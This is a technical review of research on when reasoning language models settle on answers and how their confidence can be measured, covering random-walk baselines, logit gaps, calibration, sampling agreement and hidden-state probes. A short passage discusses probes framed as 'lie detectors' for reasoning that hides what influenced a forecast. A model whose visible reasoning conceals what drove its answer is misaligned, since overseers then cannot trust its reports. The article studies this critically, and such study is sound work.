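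Over 1,276 decisions, the median commitment came 49% of the way through the reasoning, after an average of six switches between moves. The probability of the eventual move rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. In 753 decisions, a lasting choice was also stated in the text. The forced preference had settled before that statement in all but one of them, by a median of 523 tokens.

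### What a random walk would do

Any path that ends on one side has a last moment when it changed sides, so finding that moment about halfway through doesn't show that the agent made up its mind then. For example, if you toss a fair coin many times and keep a running count of heads minus tails, whichever side leads at the end will have stayed ahead since some point, even though nothing was decided at that point.

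For a long random walk with steps equally likely in either direction, the arcsine law gives the timing of the last crossing. If $x$ is a fraction of the walk's length,

$$P(\text{last crossing} \le x) = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{x}$$

At $x = 0.5$ this equals one half, so the median last crossing is halfway through. About 20% of walks cross for the last time in the first tenth, and another 20% in the last tenth. So a mixture of very early and very late commitments is not evidence of a discrete event either.

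The number and timing of the switches don't require one either. Suppose a preference between two options follows a random walk with normally distributed steps, and someone checks it 80 times. The chance that it changes sides between checks $k$ and $k+1$ is $\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan(1/\sqrt{k})$. This chance shrinks as $k$ grows because the walk has usually moved further from zero. The table compares the walk with the results of Okcu and colleagues.

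| | Agent's reasoning | Random walk |
|---|---|---|
| Median position of last switch | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Average number of switches | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Chance of a switch at the next check, first tenth | 0.133 | 0.155 |
| Chance of a switch at the next check, last tenth | 0.019 | 0.037 |

The match to a random walk is only rough, since the agent had four options and started with a bias towards moving right. Its switches also declined faster than a random walk's would. The median commitment came 32% of the way through the shortest quarter of the reasoning traces but 60% of the way through the longest quarter, whereas a random walk would give about the same median at any length. Perhaps the agent started with a real lead for one move when the decision was easy.

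The random walk is a baseline for commitment times. It doesn't explain how models reason or imply that the agent chose at random. The running total in a drift-diffusion model is also a random walk when the evidence is balanced. Even an ideal reasoner's forecasts should move unpredictably. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) shows that an exact forecast of whether the reasoning will end in a right answer has no predictable drift, because it already accounts for everything that can be expected to happen later. Real models don't meet this standard. *Martingale Score* (2025) reports that their starting beliefs consistently predict how those beliefs will change.

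The case for discrete settling would be stronger if one jump were much larger than the other changes and the model then lost sensitivity to new evidence, as rats did in Luo and colleagues' study.

### Looking for a jump

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, provide the best evidence of a jump. They cut the reasoning of three models after every sentence, forced an answer, and recorded the probability of the answer the model gave. For gpt-oss-20b on competition mathematics, this probability was usually close to its level before any reasoning or after all of it, and rarely in between. In the median trace, the largest increase after a single sentence was 4.6 times the second largest. They call the sentence that produces the largest increase the commitment boundary. Depending on the set of questions, it came 13–23% of the way through the reasoning in gemma-4-26B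 and 43–68% in gpt-oss-20b.

A random walk with steps of similar size would rarely produce such a ratio. But Scalena and colleagues kept only traces in which the model was wrong without reasoning and the reasoning raised its confidence by at least 0.5. This selection guarantees a large total rise, but not that one sentence accounts for most of it.

Steady progress can also look sudden when measured in probability. If the log-odds of an answer rise in three equal steps, from −6 to −2 to 2 to 6, the probability goes from 0.002 to 0.12 to 0.88 to 0.998. The middle increase in probability is 6.5 times as large as either of the others. Measuring the jumps in log-odds instead would show how much of the suddenness remains.

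Even a jump in log-odds could come from the evidence. In a mathematics problem, one sentence may complete the calculation. The log-odds of a fully graded system would also jump at that sentence, so the jump alone doesn't show that the model has an all-or-none mechanism.

Okcu and colleagues describe the same model, gpt-oss-20b, as settling gradually. The two results may be compatible, because Okcu and colleagues averaged over many decisions, and jumps at different times produce a smooth average, as happened with the rats. Still, an average of six switches per decision doesn't fit a single move from indecision to a fixed choice.

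Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, measure abruptness for each trace separately. Every 16 tokens, they sample 16 ways for the model to continue and count how often each answer results. If $J_k$ is the amount by which this distribution changes at step $k$, and there are $K$ steps, the measure is

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_k J_k\right)^2}{K \sum_k J_k^2}$$

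The measure of abruptness equals 1 if all $K$ steps are the same size and $1/K$ if all the change comes in one step. The test of commitment is stricter than finding the last switch between answers, because one answer must reach at least 80% of the samples and stay at or above that level until the end. Across 16 models and four sets of questions, most of the variation in both abruptness and commitment time was between traces from the same model on the same set. Some of this variation must be noise from using only 16 samples, but it seems unlikely that any of these models always settles suddenly or always settles gradually.

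### Evidence that arrives later

Scalena and colleagues tested whether the reasoning after the boundary still mattered by altering numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on AIME 2025, a harder mathematics competition. When they changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, the model kept its answer in 95% of runs. When they changed 20% of the numbers before it and cut off the rest, the model kept its answer in 61%. When they changed half the numbers instead, the rates were 72% and 27%, respectively.

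The later text clearly mattered less, but this doesn't quite show the insensitivity expected of a committed attractor. Altering only the later numbers left the original derivation in the text, so the model could read it again when it answered. A wrong number in a redundant check is also weak evidence against a completed calculation. Even so, the heavier corruption changed more than a quarter of the answers.

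Okcu and colleagues challenged the agent's choice more directly by adding a sentence to its reasoning saying that, on a second look, the correct move was the current runner-up. This changed the preferred move every time when the eventual move had a probability below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time even when it had a probability of at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the preference only 9.6% of the time. They chose the insertion points by probability, not by whether the agent had already committed, but so many reversals at 0.95 or above are hard to reconcile with a fixed choice.

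However, they forced a choice right after the added sentence, so we don't know whether the agent would have recovered if it had kept reasoning. Zhou and colleagues tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on mathematics problems. At 90 points where the model already had the right answer, they inserted a sentence with a false correction that named a specific wrong answer as correct. When they forced an answer immediately, it was right only 32% of the time and usually matched the false hint. When they let the model continue, its final answer was right 93.6% of the time, against 94.4% without the hint.

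They also measured stability in a way that avoids the problem with looking back for a last switch. They chose 379 points where the model first had a right answer, without looking at how the original reasoning ended, and generated four new continuations from each. At 348 of these points, all four continuations kept the answer. This shows that the answers were usually stable, though a graded preference with a large enough lead would be stable too.

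The recovery after a false hint is the closest of these results to an attractor, because the preference came back after being pushed away. But the model may have checked the calculation again and found the same answer. Repeating the experiment when the model holds a wrong answer and the hint gives the right one would help separate the two explanations. An attractor would tend to pull the model back to its wrong answer, while a sound recalculation should lead it to the right one.

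## Answer probabilities: graded evidence behind a single answer

A model that has settled on an answer may still represent how strong the evidence for it was. For a question with two possible answers, this might show in the gap between their logits just before the model writes one of them, since that gap determines both the answer and its probability. But a large gap could reflect either strong evidence or only a strong preference for certain words.

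### One noisy quantity behind choice and confidence

Statistical decision confidence, a framework from neuroscience, describes what the gap should look like if it tracks evidence. Let $\Delta$ be the evidence in a stimulus, positive if it favours A and negative if it favours B. The observer has access only to a noisy version of it:

$$d = \Delta + \varepsilon$$

The sign of $d$ gives the choice. Confidence is the probability that the choice is right given $d$, and it grows with the size of $d$. *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* calls this a first-order model because the same internal state supports both the choice and the confidence. If the noise is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$ and all values of $\Delta$ are equally likely beforehand, then

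$$P(\text{correct} \mid d) = \Phi(|d|/\sigma)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$.

Suppose $\sigma$ is 1 and the evidence favours A with a strength of 2. The observer wrongly chooses B only if the noise is below −2, which happens on about 2% of trials. The noise is rarely far below −2, so $d$ is usually just below zero on these errors. Its average distance from zero is 0.37 on errors and 2.06 on correct choices. With a strength of 1, errors need less noise, and their average distance from zero rises to 0.53. Stronger evidence therefore raises confidence in correct choices and lowers it in errors.

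If we plot confidence against evidence that ranges from strongly favoring B to strongly favoring A, confidence in correct choices forms a V and confidence in errors forms an upside-down V, which together make an X. Folding the plot at zero leaves two lines that start together and spread apart, so researchers call the pattern a folded X.

The pattern depends on the observer not knowing how hard each trial is. Rausch and Zehetleitner (2019), in *The folded X-pattern is not necessarily a statistical signature of decision confidence*, give the example of a driver who can't make out a traffic light in heavy rain. The driver can see the rain and should be less confident because of it. An observer who knows the strength $s$ of the evidence, but not which side it favours, should have a confidence of $1/(1+e^{-2s|d|/\sigma^2})$. The table gives the average confidence of observers who know $s$ and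 observers who don't, with $\sigma = 1$.

| Strength of evidence | Accuracy | Difficulty unknown: right | Difficulty unknown: wrong | Difficulty known: right | Difficulty known: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 84% | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.75 |

Both observers are perfectly calibrated. The first has an average confidence of 0.75 when there is no evidence, because it can't tell these trials from easier ones that happened to produce the same $d$. The second becomes more confident as the evidence gets stronger, even on trials it gets wrong, so a missing folded X doesn't show that confidence is irrational. Rausch and Zehetleitner note that several other models of confidence also produce a folded X, so finding one doesn't show that confidence is rational.

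### Testing the logit gap

*The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the logit gap behaves like $d$ in four models that accept images: Qwen2.5-VL 7B, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 12B and the reasoning model Gemini Flash 3. In the simplest tasks, a model had to say which of two noisy patches had more contrast, which of two circles was larger, or whether a shape was more angular or more round.

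A model computes the same logits every time it receives the same image, so it lacks the sensory noise that animals have. Kumaran and colleagues therefore made many images with the same strength of evidence but different irrelevant details, such as the exact noise pattern or the position of a circle. These details changed the gap between the answers' logits from image to image.

They ran four tests:

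1. The model chooses A more often as the evidence for A grows.
2. The gap, including its sign, rises with the evidence for A.
3. Among images with similar strength of evidence, a larger gap means the answer is more likely to be right.
4. The size of the gap shows the folded X.

A crude preference score could pass the first two tests, so the last two matter most. Qwen passed all four on all three tasks. Among trials of similar difficulty, each one-unit increase in the gap multiplied the odds of a right answer by 4.3 for size, 7.2 for shape and about 60 for contrast. These ratios aren't comparable with one another because the scale of the logits differs between models and tasks. As the circles differed more in size, the gap rose with a slope of 7.2 when Qwen was right and fell with a slope of 3.7 when it was wrong.

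The other models gave mostly similar results. Gemma 3's gap stayed flat on contrast errors, where it should have fallen, and Kumaran and colleagues left out Gemma 4's results on size because its accuracy was close to chance. The gap also reflected bias as well as evidence, since Qwen answered "below" only about 12.5% of the time when the two circles were equal.

The pattern also held for a question of memory. Asked which of two cities had more people, Qwen was right in 62% of 50,000 comparisons. As the population ratio increased, its gap again rose on right answers and fell on wrong ones. But although the gap followed the pattern the theory predicts, it was a weak guide to which answers to trust, separating right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.59.

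Kumaran and colleagues then told Qwen to abstain from a contrast judgment if it didn't think its answer had a 60% chance of being right. It abstained on 87.7% of trials, and its accuracy on the rest was 99.95%, compared with 92.2% overall. The size of the gap predicted abstention slightly better than the strength of the evidence did (AUROC 0.84 versus 0.80).

Kumaran and colleagues describe this policy as near-optimal because it matched a simple cutoff on the gap in 91.6% of trials. However, two unrelated policies that each abstained this often would match in 78%. Qwen was good at picking out its safest answers but applied the stated 60% threshold too strictly, since the answers it withheld were right 91% of the time.

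### When the image is blurred

Only part of the pattern held on more complex images. Qwen and Gemini were given scenes of coloured objects, blurred to varying degrees, and had to judge whether two groups were equal in number or whether a certain object was present. The gap still helped predict whether an answer was right, raising the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.07 compared with using blur alone. It also grew on right answers as the images became sharper. On errors, it stayed roughly flat in three of the four combinations of model and task and rose slightly in the fourth.

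Kumaran and colleagues leave open whether the theory fails here. Blur removes information without favouring either answer, so nobody knows how it should affect $d$. Rausch and Zehetleitner's argument suggests one explanation for the flat line. A model can presumably detect blur, as the driver can see the rain. In their simulations, the line for errors goes from falling to flat to rising as information about difficulty improves. But a crude preference score could also give a flat line, so the blurred images can't settle the question.

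The four tests also can't show whether the probabilities are calibrated. Doubling every logit gap would leave all four patterns in place but turn a probability of 0.88 into 0.98.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is a common way to correct probabilities that are too extreme. It divides every logit $z_i$ by a positive number $T$ before the softmax. Decoding uses the same division to make sampling more or less random, but here it changes only the measured confidence. One fits $T$ on questions with known answers and then applies it to new ones. With two options and a logit gap of 4, the favoured answer has a probability of 0.98 at $T = 1$, 0.88 at $T = 2$ and 0.73 at $T = 4$.

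*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) introduced the method and found it the simplest of those it tested and often the most effective. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that the method doesn't affect accuracy, because the most probable option stays the same. With two options, the ranking of answers by confidence also stays the same, so AUROC doesn't change.

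In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) fitted temperatures to the answer tokens of five open models on three sets of mathematics problems. The best temperatures were all above 1, ranging from about 1.7 to 4.5, which means every model was overconfident on every set. For Qwen3-4B on the hardest set, the fitted temperature reduced the calibration error (ECE) from 0.30 to 0.13. Isotonic regression, which can fit any rising curve, reduced it to 0.08.

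These corrections depend on the model and the questions. A correction that Ma and colleagues fitted to Llama 3.1 8B on easy problems improved its calibration on hard ones, but one fitted on the hard problems raised its ECE on the easy ones by about 0.2. Applying the temperature fitted to Qwen to Llama's answers on the easy problems raised the error by 0.66. If nearly every answer starts with a confidence close to 1, a low ECE after isotonic regression may mostly reflect bucket collapse.

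Some models contain neurons that have an effect similar to temperature scaling. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues studied these "entropy neurons" in the last layer of GPT-2, LLaMA2 7B and other models in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024). The neurons add to the hidden state in directions that have almost no effect on the logits. This makes the state longer, so when the final normalisation step rescales it to a standard size, the parts that do affect the logits shrink. The model becomes less confident but usually predicts the same token. A second group of neurons shifts the output towards or away from the distribution of token frequencies in general text.

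### Why base models are often calibrated

A base model has only learned to predict text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions, often with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that this further training hurts their calibration even when it improves accuracy.

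Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation. Training penalises a base model by $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the text that came next. Suppose a model gives its favoured answer 70% on a group of two-option questions where that answer is right 60% of the time. Its average penalty is $-0.6\ln 0.7 - 0.4\ln 0.3 = 0.696$. Lowering the probability to 60% would reduce the penalty to 0.673. Training should make such an easy improvement, and once no improvement of this kind is left, the model is calibrated.

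Reinforcement learning has no such effect if it rewards only right answers. On the same questions, a model that gives the favoured answer 60% of the time and the other answer 40% of the time is right in $0.36 + 0.16 = 52\%$ of cases. Always giving the favoured answer raises this to 60%. The reward therefore pushes the probability of the favoured answer towards 1, even when the evidence for it is weak.

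For open questions, the argument applies to the combined probability of all wordings of an answer. The model must then be able to predict, before it starts writing, how often it will give each answer. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this in more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They sampled 50 responses per question, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the confidence in that answer. Base models that answered directly, including the smallest, were almost always well calibrated, and replying in a word or a sentence made little difference.

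Instruction-tuned models were often miscalibrated, usually toward overconfidence. The type of training seems to affect calibration. In one family based on Mistral 7B, the base model and a version trained to imitate good responses were better calibrated than a version that also learned from pairs of better and worse responses. Nakkiran and colleagues state more broadly, in the version of their paper presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, that instruction tuning systematically breaks calibration.

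Other comparisons support this. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) finds that instruction-tuned models are worse calibrated than base models whatever chat format they use, so the format alone can't explain the difference. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) finds that models grow more overconfident during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The right further training can reverse this. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) starts with a Qwen3-4B model that had already gone through reinforcement learning and compares different kinds of further training on the same data. Training on correct examples left the model with an ECE of 0.034 and an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.135 and 0.81 after more reinforcement learning.

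### One answer, several wordings

Greedy decoding picks the most probable token, so it can miss the most probable answer when that answer's probability is split between wordings. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where the right answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gave "Saint" a probability of 0.24, "C" 0.13 and "St" 0.12, which came to 0.50 with a few rarer forms. Greedy decoding instead picked "Mos", the most probable single token at 0.31.

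Yeom and colleagues added up the probability of every first token that could begin the right answer. In nine instruction-tuned models, this total was at least 0.2 for between 16% and 47% of wrong answers, and the share rose with model size. They call these cases "commitment failures" and conclude that larger models often get answers wrong despite knowing them. (By commitment they mean the moment when the answer's first token appears, not the point after which the preference stops changing.)

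Most of these cases are weaker evidence than that conclusion suggests. In about 80% of them, the model started with a suitable token but then completed the answer wrongly, for example by writing "Adam Levine" when the answer was Adam Smith. A high probability for "Adam" doesn't show that the model favoured Adam Smith. The clearer cases, in which the first token was wrong, made up 3% to 10% of all errors.

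In these clearer cases, a model with 9 billion parameters gave the most probable wording of the right answer an average probability of 0.26, compared with 0.78 when it answered correctly. Some of this difference is inevitable. When a wrong token ranks first, it is more probable than every right token, so no right token can have a probability above 0.5.

Splitting probability among different wordings of the right answer also doesn't explain the errors of the largest instruction-tuned models. Nearly all of the right answer's probability was on one token, but a wrong token had a higher probability. That wrong token's probability averaged 0.57 in the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.49 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama, compared with about 0.3 in the base versions. Instruction tuning seems to have concentrated probability on the top answer, whether it was right or wrong.

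### Ten reasoning traces

Reasoning creates a different problem, because the probability of the final answer token may not show how often the model would reach that answer. Suppose a model samples ten reasoning traces for the same question. Seven end in A and three in B, but just before writing each answer, the model gives it a probability of 0.99, including the three times the answer is B.

The final token gives the probability of an answer after one particular trace. To get the probability of an answer given only the question, one has to average over the traces the model might have written:

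$$P(\text{A} \mid \text{question}) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid \text{question})\,P(\text{A} \mid \text{question}, r)$$

Here $r$ is a trace. With the ten samples, the estimate is $0.7 \times 0.99 + 0.3 \times 0.01 = 0.696$, or about 0.70. Both 0.99 and 0.70 are correct, the first for a single trace that favors the answer and the second for the average over all ten. Each trace has settled almost completely, so the uncertainty shows up only in how often the traces settle on each answer. Wang's decision circuit behaved the same way when the dots moved at random.

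Real reasoning models come close to the example. Ma and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B in its thinking mode and found that the expected calibration error of the answer tokens equalled the error rate on all three sets of problems, as it would if the model assigned nearly 100% probability to every answer it gave, right or wrong. Kumaran and colleagues had to cut Gemini's reasoning off at 90% of its length to get a graded gap, because the gap saturates once the model has stated its answer.

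Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, compared answer probability with agreement among ten sampled answers in models that answer questions about images. They scored each measure by how well it ranks answers for rejection. A score of 1 means that all wrong answers would be rejected before any correct ones, and 0 means that the ranking is no better than chance. The table shows the scores for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on visual mathematics problems.

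| | Answers directly | Prompted to reason | Trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

Reasoning made the model more accurate but left its answer probability almost useless for finding errors. To find out why, Welch and colleagues took reasoning about general-knowledge questions, blanked out every mention of the final answer, and recomputed the answer's probability. Its score for finding errors rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 for direct answers. Blanking out the same number of random tokens raised the score only to 0.21. The model therefore gave its answer a high probability largely because the answer already appeared in the reasoning.

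Agreement isn't always better. On a task of identifying cat and dog breeds, where reasoning didn't help accuracy, the score for agreement fell from 0.53 to 0.26 when the model reasoned.

Within a single trace, the tokens before the final one also give some information about errors. Ma and colleagues found that tokens throughout the reasoning were slightly less probable on average when the answer was wrong. Averaging token probabilities over the whole response reduced Llama 3.1 8B's ECE from 0.17 to 0.05 on easy problems, but only from 0.62 to 0.46 on the hardest.

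### Agreement and semantic entropy

Self-consistency means taking the most common answer from several reasoning traces, and the share of traces that agree with it can serve as a measure of confidence. Sampling ten traces takes about ten times as much compute as sampling one, though *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) describes variants that stop sampling once the votes agree.

Agreement ignores how the remaining votes are spread. Semantic entropy takes this into account. One samples several responses, uses another model to group those that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy over the groups:

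$$H = -\sum_m p_m \log_2 p_m$$

where $p_m$ is the share of responses with meaning $m$. Seven votes for A and three for B give 0.88 bits. If the three dissenting traces had each given a different answer, agreement would still be 0.70, but semantic entropy would be 1.36 bits.

Neither measure is automatically calibrated. Ten samples are few, so an observed share of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.14. Even the exact share can mislead. When Nakkiran and colleagues let base models reason about school mathematics, the most common answer was almost always right, although it often had only a weak plurality. A share of 0.70 therefore understated the chance that the most common answer was right. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned were also underconfident on these problems but overconfident on harder ones. This fits the theory, because a model that needs to reason can't predict its answer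 before it starts.

Instruction tuning may also distort the samples. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked models to produce outcomes with given probabilities and measured how much of the probability was misplaced. In three model families, the share was 16–22% for the base versions and 33–54% for the instruction-tuned ones. The result doesn't directly concern factual questions, but it is a reason not to treat the frequency of a sampled answer as the model's degree of belief.

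Repeated sampling also misses any error that the model makes every time. If all ten traces give the same wrong answer, agreement is 1 and semantic entropy is 0, as they would be if all ten were right.

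## Reading confidence from hidden states

A probe might catch some of the errors that repeated sampling misses, because it learns from answers marked right or wrong which hidden states tend to go with mistakes. It also needs only one run of the model.

### Building a probe

Researchers run the model on a large set of questions, save a hidden state $h$ from each run, and mark each answer as right ($y = 1$) or wrong ($y = 0$). They then fit a simple formula that turns the hidden state into a probability:

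$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $w$ holds one weight for each number in the hidden state, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The language model itself doesn't change. Training picks the $w$ and $b$ that minimise the cross-entropy

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\bigr]$$

which penalises the probe heavily for giving a wrong answer a high probability or a right answer a low one. A probe with thousands of weights can memorise its training questions, so only its results on held-out questions count. Choosing the best layer takes another separate set, because picking the best of 36 layers on the test questions would inflate the result.

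In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) use a simpler version that skips the fitting. They subtract the average hidden state for wrong answers from the average for right ones, then score new questions by how far their hidden states lie along the resulting direction. The scores rank questions but aren't probabilities. The method worked as well with 2,560 examples as with 48,540.

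What a probe can estimate also depends on the position of the hidden state it reads. At the end of the question, before the model has written anything, a probe can only estimate how likely the model is to answer correctly. All sampled answers to the question share that hidden state, so the probe gives them all the same score. A probe that reads a later state can also use the reasoning so far, or the answer itself.

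Kadavath and colleagues trained an early probe of the first kind in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) and called its output P(IK), the probability that "I know". Azaria and Mitchell, in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), trained a small network to tell true statements from false ones using hidden states from the end of each statement. Later work has extended the method to other tasks. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe on the last token of the prompt predicted whether the model's code would pass its tests. The probe's AUROC was 0.88, compared with 0.66 for prompt length alone.

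### Where "do I know this?" comes from

A model might estimate its uncertainty with a mechanism separate from the one that retrieves the answer, or the probe might pick up traces of the retrieval itself. In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in eight models with 2 to 13 billion parameters, mostly on questions that require recall. They sampled 32 answers to each question and trained a probe on the last layer to predict the share that were right.

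They then used a method called causal tracing. They ran a question normally, then blanked out the words that named its subject, which usually lowers both the probability $m$ of the right answer and the probe's output $p$. Next they repeated the blanked run many times, each time restoring one hidden state from the normal run. If the same parts of the model produce the answer and the confidence, each restoration should recover the same fraction of both:

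$$\frac{m_{\text{restored}} - m_{\text{blanked}}}{m_{\text{normal}} - m_{\text{blanked}}} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{blanked}}}{p_{\text{normal}} - p_{\text{blanked}}}$$

In most cases this prediction explained more than 60% of the variation in $m_{\text{restored}}$. The states that mattered most were in early layers at the subject's name and in later layers at the last token. When Teplica and colleagues instead removed whole attention or feed-forward steps, a similar prediction explained a median of 33% of the variation and did better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset.

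The confidence signal therefore seems to come largely from the parts of the model that retrieve the answer. This doesn't establish that the signal reflects whether the retrieved answer is true. The tracing left out questions where the right answer had a probability of 5% or less. The probe still gave high confidence scores on some of those questions, and Teplica and colleagues suggest that it may have been following the model's path to its wrong answer.

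### Probes on forecasting models

Sarfati and colleagues studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to predict events from news articles. It reasons in writing, then gives an answer and the probability that the answer is right. They trained probes on its hidden states and tested them on 302 questions, with ten runs per question. They also trained probes on two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air.

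| Model | ECE, probe | ECE, stated | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.044 | 0.093 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.054 | 0.287 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.102 | 0.255 | 0.78 | 0.69 |

The forecaster was overconfident when it stated probabilities above 0.5. Answers it gave with about 93% confidence were right 70% of the time, and answers at 75% were right 44% of the time. The probe corrected this overconfidence but ranked the answers no better than the stated probabilities did. For the GLM models, the probes also ranked answers better, although part of that advantage may have come from runs in which the reasoning had already revealed the answer or the probability. With those runs excluded, the AUROC advantage was 0.11 for GLM-4.5-Air and 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash, where it was not statistically significant.

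Probes on the forecaster did about as well at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, with an AUROC of about 0.76. To test how much reasoning changed the forecasts of a 32-billion-parameter version, Sarfati and colleagues gave the model an empty reasoning block and made it answer at once. Its answer matched its most common answer after full reasoning on 67% of the test questions, and on 64% and 56% of two sets of questions from Al Jazeera news. Its stated confidence was also nearly the same with and without reasoning (a rank correlation of 0.90 on the test questions). Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the immediate answer was wrong, the model corrected it after reasoning 4% of the time and gave the same wrong answer 72% of the time.

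Both the answer and the stated confidence can often be read from the hidden states before the model reasons, which is evidence that it settles early, at least on these questions.

In another test, they removed one news article at a time from the 8-billion-parameter model's prompt. In 460 of 1,303 cases, the stated probability moved by more than 0.05. In 107 of those, the written reasoning changed no more than it normally does between two runs of the same prompt. A probe's output still moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 78.5% of these.

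Sarfati and colleagues describe the probe as a "lie detector" for reasoning that hides what influenced the forecast, but that name is too strong for their evidence. Each stated probability averaged only three runs, so some of the shifts could be noise. They measured changes in the reasoning by overlap in words and characters, which would barely register a change from "likely" to "unlikely". The result still suggests that an article can affect both the hidden states and the forecast without much visible change in the reasoning.

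### Where the calibration comes from

A probe's calibration comes from its training labels. At the minimum of the cross-entropy, the slope with respect to $b$ is zero:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i) = 0$$

The probe's average confidence on its training questions therefore equals the model's accuracy on them, whatever the hidden states contain. Suppose the hidden states encoded only a question's topic, and the model was right on 80% of history questions and 40% of chemistry questions. The probe would learn to output 0.8 for history and 0.4 for chemistry, and it would be perfectly calibrated even if the model had no estimate of its own accuracy.

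The forecasting results fit this account. Probes that weighted tokens with a learned attention step were persistently overconfident, while probes that used the covariance of the hidden states ranked answers equally well and were much better calibrated. Both types read the same model, so the difference in calibration came from the probes.

A fair comparison would also adjust the forecaster's stated confidence using questions with known answers, but this was not done. The stated confidence ranked answers as well as the probe did, so adjusting it might have removed most of the gap in ECE. Sarfati and colleagues conclude that overconfidence is a failure of self-report more than of self-knowledge, but for this model, poor scaling of the stated confidence would explain the result just as well.

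They did make the fairer comparison on competition mathematics, using a version of Qwen3-8B trained to state calibrated confidence. After adjustment, its stated confidence had a slightly lower ECE than the probe (0.125 against 0.143). But the probe's AUROC was 0.93, against 0.87 for the best alternative, a measure based on token probabilities. This advantage in ranking is better evidence that the hidden states hold extra information, because rescaling alone can't produce it. Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed near chance, as expected if the real probe had learned something about correctness.

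A probe that is well calibrated on average can also be worse at detecting some kinds of failure than others. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) describes a probe that updates its estimate after every reasoning step and is calibrated on held-out problems. It overlooked failures caused by gaps in the model's capability more often than near misses.

### Difficulty or correctness

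If the right and wrong answers that AUROC compares come from different questions, a probe can rank them correctly just by recognising the easier question. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, separates the two kinds of comparison:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of right-wrong pairs that come from the same question. Many studies collect one answer per question, which makes $\lambda$ zero. Their AUROC can't show whether the probe detects anything about a particular attempt.

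Bulut reconstructed a published result in which a probe predicted success at mathematics after only four tokens of reasoning. The probe's AUROC was 0.849 across problems, but only 0.496, which is chance, among attempts at the same problem. The second figure comes from 22 problems that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, with 256 attempts at each. Even a probe trained to find differences between attempts at the same problem reached only 0.556 after 32 tokens. Bulut also predicted the correctness of 192,315 answers from DeepSeek-R1 with an AUROC of 0.873, using only the success or failure of other attempts at the same problem.

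*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested a probe on hidden states 48 tokens into the reasoning. On runs that had not yet stated an answer, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for surface features of the text. Some signal remained when comparing two answers to the same question. But across questions, the hidden states did no better than a language model fine-tuned to read the visible text. These results cover at most the first few hundred tokens, and later states may hold more signal.

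Difficulty is still a legitimate basis for confidence, particularly before there is an answer to assess. It then matters whether the probe measures how hard the question is for this model or how hard it is in general. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) used competition problems with difficulty ratings based on students' results. Probes predicted the students' difficulty well (rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87) and the model's own success rate less well (0.40 to 0.64). Even so, the probe's estimates predicted the model's failures better than the student ratings did. When gpt-oss-20b reasoned for longer, its accuracy on mathematics rose from 87% to 92%, but the AUROC of the pre-answer probe fell from 0.78 to 0.64. That makes sense if, with longer reasoning, the outcome depends more on what the model does after reading the question.

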